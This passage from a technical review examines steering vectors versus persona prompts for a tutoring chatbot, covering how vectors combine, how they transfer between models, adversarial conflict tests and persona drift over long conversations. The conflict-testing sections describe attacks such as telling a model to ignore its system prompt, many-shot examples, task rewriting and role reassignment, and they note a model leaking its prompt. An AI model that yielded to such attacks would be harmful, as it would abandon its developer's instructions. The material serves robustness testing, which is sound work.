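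Some vectors did badly even on the kind of question that produced them. Six vectors were among the ten most effective in both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. Six others were among the ten least effective in both: tweets, screenplays, rhyme, third-person narration, question-and-answer structure and conditional sentences. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for habits that models already have and that affect a whole reply. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, but steering pushes equally on every word. Some traits worked well in only one model, such as emojis in Qwen and onomatopoeia in Llama.

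They then used the same vectors and strengths on 125 summaries and 100 emails, based on documents such as news articles, film reviews and research papers. Many traits became much weaker. Second-person narration and headers transferred poorly in both models. The tweet style became stronger in both, perhaps because a summary is already short.

More traits weakened sharply in summaries than in emails. Subbiah and colleagues think this is because summaries are usually impersonal, but the two tasks also tested different traits. The summaries had to rhyme or read like screenplays, while the emails had to be formal, sarcastic or full of emojis. The judge also changed, from GPT-4.1-mini with a scale of 0 to 100 to GPT-4o with a scale of −2 to 2, so part of the apparent loss may come from the scoring. The experiment shows that a trait can score well on the extraction questions and still be weak in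 another task, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much weaker the trait becomes.

Steering can still be useful for summaries. In a test on news articles, the vectors in *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) controlled most of the properties measured, although the quality of the text suffered.

### Adding vectors together

The simplest way to make the tutor both playful and brief is to add the vectors for the two traits. How well this works depends partly on the angle between them. If both vectors have a length of 1 and their cosine similarity is c, adding the second changes the push along the first from 1 to 1 + c. *ORBIT* (2026), a study of several ways to combine traits, reports a similarity of −0.45 at one layer between the vectors for concise and expert writing, and 0.46 between those for casual and empathetic writing. At unit length, adding the concise and expert vectors therefore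 reduces the push along each to 0.55 times the intended amount, while adding the casual and empathetic vectors increases it to 1.46 times. If one vector is much longer than the other, it dominates the sum.

Subbiah and colleagues compared four ways of combining two vectors:

- *Orthogonalised*: subtract from one vector the part that points along the other, then add them.
- *Different layers*: apply each vector at its own layer.
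- *Tuned mean*: multiply each vector by its own best strength and take the average.
- *Unit norm*: scale both vectors to a length of 1, average them and multiply by a shared strength.

The table shows the average score for the two traits, the change from steering for one trait at a time, and coherence, all measured on the kind of question used to produce the vectors.

| Method | Qwen: traits | change | coherence | Llama: traits | change | coherence |
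|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 46.8 | −28.5 | 36.8 | 56.5 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 | −26.6 | 40.5 | 53.0 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 45.4 | −29.9 | 47.9 | 52.3 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 36.5 | −40.1 | 97.0 | 46.2 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 56.4 | −20.1 | 75.9 | 49.2 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method weakened the traits by at least 15 points, and only the unit-norm methods kept coherence above 75. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) explains why using different layers can fail to keep two vectors from interfering with each other. The vector at the later layer is computed from unsteered activations, but the vector at the earlier layer has already changed the activations that reach it.

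When Subbiah and colleagues combined up to four traits, this time on summaries and emails, trait scores fell further under every method. At four traits, most methods scored zero or below on the scale from −2 to 2. Some of this decline under the unit-norm method is expected, because it splits a shared strength among the traits. With a strength of 8 and two perpendicular vectors, it pushes the model 4 units towards each trait. With four vectors, it pushes only 2 units towards each, and the total push shrinks from about 5.7 units to 4. The smaller total push would also explain why coherence rose under this method as traits were added. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising the strength with the number of traits, which means retuning it whenever that number changes.

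### A case where the arithmetic worked

*PERSONA* reports much better results with vectors for the Big Five traits. It treats each end of a trait as a separate target, for example outgoing and solitary for extraversion. The table gives judges' scores from 0 to 100 with the inventive and nervous vectors both added at a strength of 1. It also includes scores for carelessness, which was not a target.

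| Vectors added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

The two vectors worked almost as well together as they did separately, and their side effects added up. The inventive vector raised carelessness by 0.7 points and the nervous vector raised it by 7.7, which, added to the starting score of 2.8, gives the 11.2 in the last row. In another experiment, changing the strength of the compassionate vector from −1 to 2 raised agreeableness from 85 to 98 but moved extraversion by only about 2 points.

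The two studies used the same recipe and both worked with Qwen2.5-7B, so neither the recipe nor the model is likely to explain the disagreement. The change of task doesn't explain it either, because Subbiah and colleagues tested pairs on the original kind of question. The difference in vector strengths probably matters most. Subbiah and colleagues had set each vector about as high as coherence allowed, so adding another at full strength could easily make the output incoherent. The nervous vector in *PERSONA* was well below its maximum, since doubling its strength raised the score from 45.6 to 96.8. The inventive and nervous vectors were also nearly perpendicular, and the scores for the pair cover traits but not coherence. Broad personality traits may also combine more easily than specific rules about rhyme or ampersands.

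Some of the trait vectors in *PERSONA* pointed in similar directions. The similarity was 0.75 between calm and dependable and 0.64 between outgoing and careless, so a developer who makes a tutor more outgoing should check whether the tutor also makes more mistakes.

*PERSONA* also tests steering on 800 scenes from role-played conversations, which are closer to real use. Before each reply, the model chose how strongly to apply each vector. A judge preferred the steered replies to unsteered ones in 73% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model. This is encouraging evidence that combined vectors can work outside the extraction questions. But the method also analyses each situation before steering, and the comparison doesn't show how much a prompt containing the same analysis would have improved the replies without steering.

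*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) likewise found that simply adding the vectors reliably combines a language with a behaviour such as conciseness, provided each vector is applied at the right layer and strength. The developer should therefore tune the playful and brief vectors together, starting each below the strength that works best alone. Testing five strengths for each of two vectors means 25 combinations, which is manageable, but four vectors would mean 625.

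Some pairs of traits are hard to separate because they usually appear together in the examples. A school may want a tutor that is warm but not sycophantic. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) plotted the examples for these two traits and found almost none that were warm without being sycophantic, even after removing the overlap between the vectors. Subtracting one vector from the other can't supply the missing examples. The developer would do better to collect replies that correct a pupil kindly and extract the warmth vector from those.

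### Further training of the same model

A new model version changes the activations even when the pupils' questions stay the same. If the new version comes from further training of the old one, the old vector may still work. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* tested this over an unusually long stretch of training, by taking vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from copies of OLMo-3-7B saved during pre-training and adding them to the finished chat model. Vectors from as early as 0.22% of the way through could still steer it, and later ones generally had larger effects.

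The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training, but this is far above the magnitude of around 0.016 that is typical for two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A vector with a similarity of 0.3 has 30% of its length along the later direction, so steering strongly enough with it can bring out the trait.

The effect of a given steering strength is less stable across model versions than the vector's direction. Preference training, in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies, made the chat model much harder to steer towards evil and sycophancy. In a second model, Apertus-8B, most vectors from early in pre-training remained useful, but those for evil had almost no effect on the chat version unless they came from late in pre-training. The researchers scaled each vector to the typical size of the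 activations in the model they were steering. Without this correction, the old strength may be too weak or too strong for a new model.

Some developers write a steering vector permanently into the weights instead of adding it while the model runs. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) found that later fine-tuning could largely undo the steered behaviour while reversing less than 1% of the change to the weights. Developers therefore still need to test the model's replies, even if they inspect the weights. The paper recommends steering at run time where possible, because the developer can recompute the vector after each update.

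### Moving to a different model

Two separately trained models can represent the same trait in different directions, even with the same architecture. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) studied this in very small models and found that a vector from one could have the opposite effect in another. Its remedy is to run the same text through both models, calculate the rotation that best aligns their activations, and rotate the vector before using it. Extracting a new persona vector from a few hundred replies is probably safer, and the developer needs to test the result either way.

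The settings may not carry over either. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other steering methods on models from many families. One of them, DoLa, compares predictions from early and late layers to make answers more factual. It clearly helped the first generation of Llama but made little difference to most of the other models, and it lowered some scores for Qwen 2.

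The remaining methods, function vectors and task vectors, turn worked examples of a task into a vector meant to replace those examples. The researchers tested these methods on up to 36 models and 11 tasks, such as finding antonyms and translating words. The table shows how often the vector reached a given share of the accuracy the same model achieved with five examples in its prompt.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
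|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, usual settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, tuned settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The failure rates that Da Silva and colleagues found may not apply to persona vectors, which they didn't test. A function vector has to produce one correct word, while a persona vector only has to change the manner of a reply. Their finding that tuning helps is more relevant to persona vectors. The best layer again varied widely between models, so a developer who moves to a new model should repeat the search for a layer and strength before concluding that steering doesn't work there.

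### Persona prompts after a model update

A persona prompt is easier to transfer between models because any chat model can take it as input, but its effect can change too. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models short descriptions of people and changed one attribute at a time, such as tolerance for risk. They measured how much each change shifted the log-odds between two answers, testing 57 attributes in seven pairs of models. Each pair had a pre-trained model and a version with further training.

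Training strengthened some persona effects and weakened others. In OLMo-3, it strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of task. Zhou and colleagues also used the pattern of changes in one pair of model versions to predict the changes in another, adjusting only the pattern's overall size. In 40 of 42 cases, these predictions were worse than assuming that every effect changed by the same factor.

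Most of these comparisons involve much more training than an ordinary update, and they concern simulated people rather than an assistant's own character. For three models, Zhou and colleagues also examined a later step, preference training, on its own. For that step, scaling the effects of all attributes by a single factor left 22% to 31% of the error that came from assuming no change, compared with 63% to 97% for the earlier fine-tuning. A small update may therefore strengthen or weaken most persona effects by a similar factor, but the developer can't know this without measuring several traits on the new model.

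To make that measurement useful, the developer should keep the old test questions, prompts and judge, and change only the model. If the prompt changes too, either change could be the reason the tutor is less patient. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, rewording the prompts changed the pattern of persona effects enough that, in all six pairs tested, fitting the pattern again predicted new answers better than reusing the old one. Replacing only the worked examples in the prompt often did less harm.

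## Testing against conflicting instructions and adversarial prompts

Users don't always want the persona a developer has chosen. One pupil may ask the playful tutor to stop joking, and another may tell it to forget its instructions and do the homework. Both messages conflict with the system prompt or steering vector the developer used to produce the persona.

Before testing a model on conflicting instructions, the developer has to decide which instruction should prevail. A tutor with a joking persona should comply when a pupil asks for fewer jokes, but not when a pupil tries to talk it out of its rules. A method that resists every instruction would protect the rules but also ignore the reasonable request for fewer jokes. Most experiments on such conflicts measure only resistance, so a method that scores well in them may still annoy users.

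### A description that cancelled a vector

In one experiment, the prompt completely overrode steering with personality vectors. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, built vectors for the Big Five traits. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Prince Hamlet and Hermione Granger, and briefly explain each answer. The answers gave every character a score on each trait, and the explanations served as a description of the character. When playing Logan Roy from the television series *Succession*, for example, the model strongly agreed that it felt little concern for others.

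They then put each description in the system prompt, asked the model ten ordinary questions and recorded its activations. Instead of subtracting one average from another, they used linear regression to find the weights w that best predict a trait score from the activations a:

score = w · a + b

The regression weights form a direction that can serve as a steering vector. These directions detected traits well, cleanly separating adjectives that express a trait from those that express its opposite, even though the regression had used no adjective lists.

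Frising and Balcells steered the model by adding the extraversion vector at the last token of the input, in every layer. They kept the strength between −0.4 and 0.4 because replies turned into gibberish outside that range. They gave the model ten statements, five typical of extraverts ("I am the life of the party") and five typical of introverts, and had it pick the five that suited it best. With the best version of the vector, its choices moved from introverted to extraverted as the strength increased. When the system prompt contained a description of an extravert, the vector had no visible effect at any strength.

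The vectors also had little effect on open-ended replies, such as an answer to a dissatisfied customer. Frising and Balcells judged this by reading the replies, without scoring them, and they note that personality may be hard to see in such answers. They also suggest that the customer-service setting may have overridden the vector, as the character description did, and that models may give words priority over changes to the activations. One trait in one model is weak evidence for that conclusion, and several other studies found the opposite.

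### Telling the model to ignore its system prompt

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained steering vectors on pairs of replies, one with a concept and one without it. Training adjusted each vector so that adding it to the model's activations made the reply with the concept more likely, and removing its direction from them made the other reply more likely. The adversarial test used 20 simple rules about what a reply contains, like "include a telephone number". The researchers used either a prompt or a vector to try to suppress the behaviour each rule described, while the user's message told the model not to follow its system prompt.

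The table shows results for three Gemma models. The score runs from 0 to 2 and is the harmonic mean of three ratings: whether the reply avoided the behaviour, answered the question and was fluent.

| Method | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt before the user's message | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Prompt after the user's message | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Vector | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

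The prompts did worse as the models got larger. Wu and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at following instructions, including an instruction to ignore other instructions. The vector did much better in all three models, but its score depended on the layer. In Gemma 2 9B, it scored 0.95 at layer 20 but 0.52 at layer 31, slightly below the better of the two prompts.

The test probably exaggerates the advantage of vectors, for two reasons that Wu and colleagues don't discuss. First, the attack was a message telling the model to ignore its system prompt, and a vector adds no text for such a message to refer to. Second, the researchers put the "system prompt" directly before or after the user's request, and Gemma 2 has no separate place for one. A model that receives the developer's instructions separately, and is trained to rank them above the user's, may resist the attack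 better.

A test without the attack supports this caution. Wu and colleagues rewrote users' requests to call for a concept, while using a prompt or a vector to suppress it. The prompt scored higher than the vector in every model, with 1.26 against 1.03 in the 27B model. The concepts and scoring differed from those in the attack test, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, it seems that a prompt can work when users ask for the forbidden concept but fail when they attack the prompt itself.

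They also filled the 12B model's context with example exchanges that broke the rule. As the number of examples grew, the vector did much better than a prompt placed before the user's message, but only about as well as one placed after it. This reversed the two prompts' ranking from the first attack, so a developer who tested only one attack could put the instructions in the wrong place. When the prompt came after the message, the model also sometimes revealed its contents in the reply.

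### Asking the model to leave the concept out

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a fairer attack. They used prompts and vectors to add concepts to replies, such as terms from biochemistry, then had another model rewrite the users' requests to also require that the reply leave the concept out. This attack doesn't mention a system prompt, so it gives the vector no special advantage. Prompting was again the weakest method across 50 concepts.

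Bao and colleagues compared two kinds of trained steering vector. One acts on every token of the prompt and the reply. The other acts on only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, but it can still affect the reply because the model uses those changed tokens when generating it. The most robust method was a vector that acted on every token and was trained on pairs of replies.

That robustness came with a large loss of accuracy. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a small set of school mathematics problems when the same methods were used to steer the answers toward unrelated concepts. Both vectors come from training on pairs of replies.

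| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Prompt | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Vector on every token | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Vector on four tokens | 50.3 | 66.8 | 79.2 |

A tutor that keeps its character under attack is useless if it gets more than nine in ten sums wrong. Reducing the vector's strength to 80% or 50% didn't remove the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Applying the vector to four tokens was a better compromise, although it still lowered accuracy by 18 to 29 percentage points.

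The task was unusually hard because talking about biochemistry interferes with doing a sum, and even the prompt lowered accuracy. A playful manner should interfere less. But the result is a good reason to test accuracy at the same strength that resists the attack. A developer who measures robustness at a high strength and accuracy at a low one will get two good results that no single setting can achieve together.

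On the longer prompts of the mathematics problems, which averaged about 1,000 tokens, the four-token vector added the concept less successfully than the every-token vector in both Gemma models, but more successfully in Qwen. The plain prompt had the best overall steering score in all three models. An advantage measured on one-line questions may therefore not hold for a tutor that reads long essays.

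### The same words as a prompt and as a vector

A steering vector may outperform a prompt only because the prompt was poorly written. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, addressed this by deriving the vector from the prompt. They recorded Gemma 2 9B's activations with and without a prompt that asked for responsible answers, then subtracted the second set from the first. Adding the difference to the activations protected the model against adversarial requests significantly better than the prompt did. Both methods used the same instruction, so its content can't explain the gap.

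The main comparison covered harmful requests combined with 48 kinds of attack. The model responded safely to 70% of them without any added control and to 79% with the better of two prompts. The safe share was 91% with a vector computed as the ordinary difference between mean activations for safe and unsafe answers, and 96% with the new method. The new method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many separate features, and builds the vector only from features that are stronger and more frequent in safe answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the new method had a smaller advantage over the better prompt, with 71% safe responses compared with 64%.

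Steering Gemma towards safe answers did little damage to its mathematical accuracy. On a standard set of problems, the ordinary vector lowered accuracy from 75.7% to 75.2%, and the new method lowered it to 71.7%. Robustness therefore doesn't always bring the heavy losses that Bao and colleagues found. Those losses probably depend on how strongly a vector is applied and how unrelated its target is to the task.

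Wang and colleagues propose that steering works better because it keeps the model's attention on the harmful part of a request, which many attacks try to hide. They measured more attention there under steering, but this doesn't show that the extra attention caused the refusals. They also acknowledge that their method had limited effect on personality, so the safety results may not carry over to a persona such as a cheerful tutor.

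One of their results shows that a broken model can get a perfect score on an attack test that counts only bad replies. They varied the steering strength from −10 to 10, where negative values push the model towards unsafe answers. The safety score fell to 17% as the strength became more negative, but below −8 it jumped back to 100% because the model was repeating harmless fragments, which the safety measure counted as successes. At the positive end of the range, the score also reached 100% while fluency collapsed.

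### Conflicts over style

Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) studied a case closer to style than safety or mentions of biochemistry are. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, they steered models between alternatives such as Python and C++ by adding ordinary difference-of-means vectors at every token. They then gave three models prompts that explicitly requested the opposite of what the vector promoted.

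The vectors often overrode the request, most reliably for common choices such as Python and NumPy and less reliably for rarer ones such as the libraries Boost and CuPy. Of the three models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B showed the strongest but most uneven effect, and Llama 3.1 8B showed a more moderate one. Stronger steering gave more control until the output became repetitive or incomplete. The judge checked only which language or library a reply used, so some replies counted as successes may contain code that doesn't run.

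A user who asks for C++ and gets Python would see these successes as failures, because the model ignored the request. The choice of programming language may also be easier to override than a manner of speaking. A program that begins in Python will almost certainly continue in Python, so the vector may only need to override the request at the start, whereas a playful tone has to last through the whole reply. This is an inference from how programs work, and Rahman and colleagues didn't test it.

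Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, compared a prompt and a vector as ways to control a model's writing style. They wanted to stop companies from training models on a competitor's outputs, so they had the model write its reasoning in styles that are hard to learn from, one of which was dense jargon. They then gave Gemma 3 12B a system prompt that forbade jargon and demanded plain English. The model switched to simple sentences when the jargon came from a style prompt, but kept using jargon when it came from a vector.

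This is a demonstration with one sample of each kind and no scores. The two samples seem to answer different problems, since the steered one discusses saving up for what appears to be a wallet. The steered sample is also barely coherent, and at one point it says it will switch to differential calculus, although the problem is presumably simple arithmetic. The steered style did persist despite the conflicting instruction, but a reader couldn't learn anything from the reply. In a separate example with a different style, steering led the model to round too early and answer $9.96 instead of $10, so a style vector can also change the content.

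### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in many ways at once, and none was designed to explain the others' results. Still, comparing the studies can rule out some explanations, or at least make them less likely.

The difference between training a vector and computing it from averages can't fully explain why some vectors outlast prompts. Trained vectors are usually stronger, and those of Wu and colleagues and Bao and colleagues outlasted prompts. But so did the plain averages that Rahman and colleagues used and the ordinary difference of means that Wang and colleagues tested.

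Frising and Balcells found their vector by regression, which may matter. Regression finds the weights that best predict a trait, and these can differ from the direction that produces it. Suppose one activation number rises with both extraversion and reply length, and a second rises with length alone. The best prediction of extraversion subtracts the second number from the first, so w = (1, −1). If extraverted and introverted examples are equally long on average, their difference of means points along (1, 0). Steering with w would therefore also push towards shorter replies, leaving less of its strength for extraversion. This would fit Torop and colleagues' finding that a good detector can work poorly for steering, but Frising and Balcells didn't compare their vector with a difference of means.

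Whether vectors add or suppress a behaviour doesn't explain the disagreement either. Vectors did better than prompts both when Wu and colleagues used them to suppress a behaviour that the user tried to bring out and when Bao and colleagues used them to add one that the user tried to keep out. The model's existing tendencies seem to matter more. Rahman and colleagues' vectors were weakest for rare libraries, and in *PERSONA*, self-interest, which conflicts with safety training, was hard to steer even at high strengths. Wang and colleagues had the easier job of strengthening refusals that the model had already learned in training. Vectors may hold up better than prompts mainly when they push the model towards behaviour it already tends towards. That pattern doesn't explain Frising and Balcells' result well, since their vector could produce both introverted and extraverted choices before they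 added the description.

The number of steered tokens is a more plausible explanation. Frising and Balcells steered only the last token of the input, so the model wrote the rest of a long reply with the full character description in its context and no further steering. Rahman and colleagues steered every token, as did the most robust vector in Bao and colleagues' tests. But steering only a few tokens doesn't always fail, since Bao and colleagues' four-token vectors still resisted the attack better than a prompt did. They had trained those vectors for exactly those positions, though, and warn that a vector made for every token can't simply be applied to a few.

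The strength of the steering and the way its effect is measured may explain much of the rest. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, the context and the vector add up as log-odds, so a vector could have an effect that barely shows in the model's choices. Suppose the strongest coherent steering changes the log-odds of an extraverted choice by 3 in either direction. From a neutral starting point of 0, the probability ranges from 5% to 95%. If a character description adds 6, the log-odds range from 3 to 9, and the probability from 95% to 99.99%. The vector changes the log-odds by as much as before, but the model picks the extraverted statement almost every time.

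Tan and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. Like Frising and Balcells, they steered only the last token, but their slopes still showed an effect under prompts that asked for the opposite trait. Frising and Balcells counted choices, which would miss a shift too small to change the choice.

The test may also have given the description an unusual advantage. Half of the ten statements came from the questionnaire that the character descriptions were based on. If the description in the conflict test was of the same kind, it contained an extravert's comments on some of the statements the model had to choose between, so the model could find those answers in its prompt. A sentence such as "you are outgoing" would help much less.

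The most plausible explanation is that steering at one token was too weak to compete with a long and very relevant description, and that the test was too coarse to show whatever effect remained. Researchers could check this inference fairly easily by repeating the forced choice with steering at one token and at every token, with a long description and with a single sentence, and recording the probabilities of all the statements. If the vector still made no difference to the probabilities, Frising and Balcells' hierarchy would be much more convincing.

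### Running a conflict test

The school's developer cares less about general findings than about how this tutor behaves. To test it, the developer needs to send it the same messages with no control, with a persona prompt and with the vector. The playfulness scores below are invented.

| Pupil's message | No control | Prompt | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 20 | 70 | 56 |
| Asks for no jokes | 6 | 12 | 34 |
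| Tells the tutor to ignore its instructions | 18 | 24 | 52 |

As with new tasks, the developer should compare gains over the tutor with no control:

share retained = gain under the conflict / gain on ordinary questions

On ordinary questions, the prompt adds 50 points and the vector adds 36. When a pupil asks for no jokes, the prompt adds 6 points (12% of its usual gain) and the vector adds 28 (78%). When a pupil attacks the instructions, the prompt again retains 12% of its gain and the vector retains 94%.

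The vector resists more strongly in both rows, but the second row is a legitimate request, so the prompt works better there. The developer could switch the vector off when a pupil asks for a different tone. Ngo and Chattopadhyay's defence uses a similar switch, turning steering on only for users a detector has flagged as suspicious. They assume a working detector and didn't build one. A tutor's detector would need its own tests, since a pupil could learn to trigger it.

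Tests should include several forms of attack, such as telling the model to disregard its instructions, giving it many examples of the unwanted behaviour, rewriting the task to require that behaviour, or assigning the model a new role. The developer should keep at least one form out of all tuning and use it only in the final test, because a setting that resists familiar attacks may fail against a new one. The same attacks can test a fine-tuned persona by asking it to break character. They can also test activation capping, which changes activations only when they leave a set range.

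Every reply also needs scores for coherence and correctness, and someone should read a sample of the apparent successes. The developer should include both attacks that mention instructions and attacks that don't, since those that do put prompts at a disadvantage. Even then, a fixed list of attacks measures resistance only to that list, but a determined pupil can adapt each message to the last reply.

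## Testing over long conversations and resumed sessions

A tutor's persona can drift over a long conversation even if the pupil never tries to make the tutor abandon it. By the fortieth message of a homework session, the system prompt is a small part of the model's input, and most of the rest is the pupil's messages and the tutor's replies. To test for drift, the developer has to measure the persona at many points without disturbing the conversation, and separate the effect of length from the effect of a new subject.

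### Measuring drift turn by turn

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, developed an early procedure for testing over long conversations. Two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. One might be told to answer in French and the other to be joyful. The researchers then go back to each round, replace the user's message with a fixed probe question, such as what the model would do in London as a tourist, and generate a new answer. A short program scores that answer from 0 to 1. For the French prompt, the score is the estimated probability that the answer is in French. The probe and its answer never enter the conversation, so measuring one round doesn't affect later ones.

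Across 200 such conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its system prompt within the eight rounds, and GPT-3.5 drifted too. Both models are long out of date, but newer ones also drift, as the 2026 experiments below show.

A program can recognise French more easily than it can recognise patience. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, instead ask a simulated person about their concerns, emotions and motivation at every stage and convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They then compute

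drift at turn t = 1 − cosine similarity(answer at turn t, answer at the start)

and summarise a conversation by the area under the curve of drift against turns. Suppose one persona has drifted by 0.1 at turn 10 and 0.3 at turn 20, and another has already drifted by 0.3 at turn 10 and stays there. Both finish at 0.3, but joining the points with straight lines gives areas of 2.5 and 4.5, because the second persona spent longer away from its starting point.

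This distance counts every change, whether or not it matters. A tutor that answers the same question twice in a row will word its answers differently, so the distance won't be zero. The developer has to measure this normal variation first, and still needs a judge to tell whether the tutor has become less playful or has just chosen another joke.

The subject usually changes during a long conversation as well, so the developer can take messages from different points in it, send each one to the tutor in a fresh conversation, and compare the new replies with the original ones. The playfulness scores below are invented.

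| Pupil's message | Reply in the long conversation | Reply in a fresh conversation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 69 | 70 | −1 |
| 10th | 58 | 66 | −8 |
| 20th | 45 | 64 | −19 |
| 30th | 38 | 52 | −14 |

Playfulness falls by 31 points between the replies to the 2nd and 30th messages. When the same messages are sent in new conversations, it still falls by 18 points, perhaps because the later messages ask for marks, so the earlier conversation accounts for only 13 points of the drop. This comparison works only with messages that make sense on their own, so it can't include a message like "do that one again".

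### Why a persona fades

One proposed cause is that the system prompt gets less of the model's attention as the conversation grows. When a model writes a token, each of its attention heads divides its attention among all the tokens so far, in shares that add up to 1. If the shares were equal, a 200-token system prompt would get 20% of the attention in a 1,000-token text and 2% in a 10,000-token text.

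Li and colleagues measured this share in one attention head of Llama 2 7B. It stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If attention were divided evenly across the text, the share would also have fallen during each reply, so the amount of text doesn't explain the pattern. The researchers treat the link between attention and drift as a hypothesis. In its favour, a method that boosts attention to the system prompt balanced stability and performance better than two alternatives, one of which repeated the prompt before each user message.

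A second cause is that models copy their own earlier replies. We saw this with questionnaires, when models given a falsified history of middle answers chose more of them. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* reports a related effect in 12 models. Compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with requirements stayed at 100%. Each time a model obeys a requirement, it leaves an example in the conversation for later replies to copy, which doesn't happen when it obeys a prohibition.

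A tutoring model told to end each reply with a question may keep doing so throughout a long conversation, but gradually start giving final answers despite being told never to. Developers should test prohibitions late in the conversation. Rewriting them as requirements, such as "reply with a hint", may also help.

Models also adapt to whoever they are talking to. Li and colleagues tested whether a model would follow the instruction given to the other chatbot in the conversation. It gradually began to do so, although it had seen only the other chatbot's replies. Luo and Laban call this problem echoing, where one speaker comes to mirror its partner. Adaptation can't fully explain drift, because Llama 2 also drifted when its partner had no system prompt.

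As a persona fades, the model's default character tends to return. *Persistent Personas?* (2026) tested dialogues of more than 100 rounds and found that replies in character became increasingly similar to those the same models gave without a persona. The persona faded more in conversations with a goal, where the models had to follow instructions as well as stay in character. This is a problem for a tutor, since most tutoring has a goal. The developer should also run the test without a persona, to see how much of the difference remains at each point.

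Shortening a long conversation may not restore the persona. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real coding sessions and tested 23 models for drift. A model that denies having preferences in a fresh chat may state them directly after a long session. Agent software often *compacts* a long session by replacing older messages with a summary, but compaction neither reset the drift nor made it worse. If the volume of text were the only cause, compaction should have reduced the drift. Lu and colleagues found only slight drift in coding conversations, but they measured the model's activations, which may not change much when the model becomes franker about its preferences.

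### Steady answers and fading behaviour

Probe questions can miss drift if the model only has to look up the answer in its prompt. *Stable Personas* therefore compared models' self-reports with observers' ratings. The researchers gave seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5.1, either no persona or one with high, moderate or low symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each model filled in a 12-item symptom questionnaire with a maximum score of 36. Three LLM judges, which had not seen the persona prompt, rated the model's writing on the observer version of the questionnaire.

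In 3,473 separate conversations, each model described a typical workday in a single reply. Scores differed little between identical runs, and the assigned persona explained about 90% of the variation in both measures. Rewording the persona prompt explained less than 1%, but this understates the effect of wording, because the 28-point gap between the high and low personas on self-reports makes any other difference look small. For the moderate persona, the average self-report was 21.1 with a prompt in ordinary words and 15.1 with a prompt that expressed the same traits as numerical ratings.

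The researchers then followed 1,370 conversations for 18 turns. The model's partner asked simple follow-up questions and offered no opinions.

| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 12 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High symptoms | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate symptoms | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Low symptoms | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
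| None | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Self-reports hardly changed, but the observers' scores fell by a fifth for the high persona and almost as much for the moderate one. The persona prompt was still in the model's context whenever it filled in the questionnaire, so it could give answers that matched the persona however it had been behaving. Both measures put the three assigned personas in the same order, but they were far apart for models without a persona (bottom row), which reported moderate symptoms and displayed almost none.

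The behaviour probably declined more steeply than these scores, because the judges at turn 18 rated everything the model had written, including the first six turns. If their ratings work like an average of all the turns so far, the high persona scored 17.5 in the first six turns, 13.1 in the next six (2 × 15.3 − 17.5), and 11.4 in the last six (3 × 14.0 − 2 × 15.3).

But some of the fall may not be drift. The researchers mention that the topic may have moved to matters where ADHD is less visible, that the bland partner gave the model little reason to elaborate, and that judges may treat long texts differently. Agreement between the judges also fell, from a coefficient of 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18. Five psychologists gave ratings close to the judges', but only for 20 of the single-reply workdays. Replies to the same questions in fresh conversations would have resolved some of this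 uncertainty.

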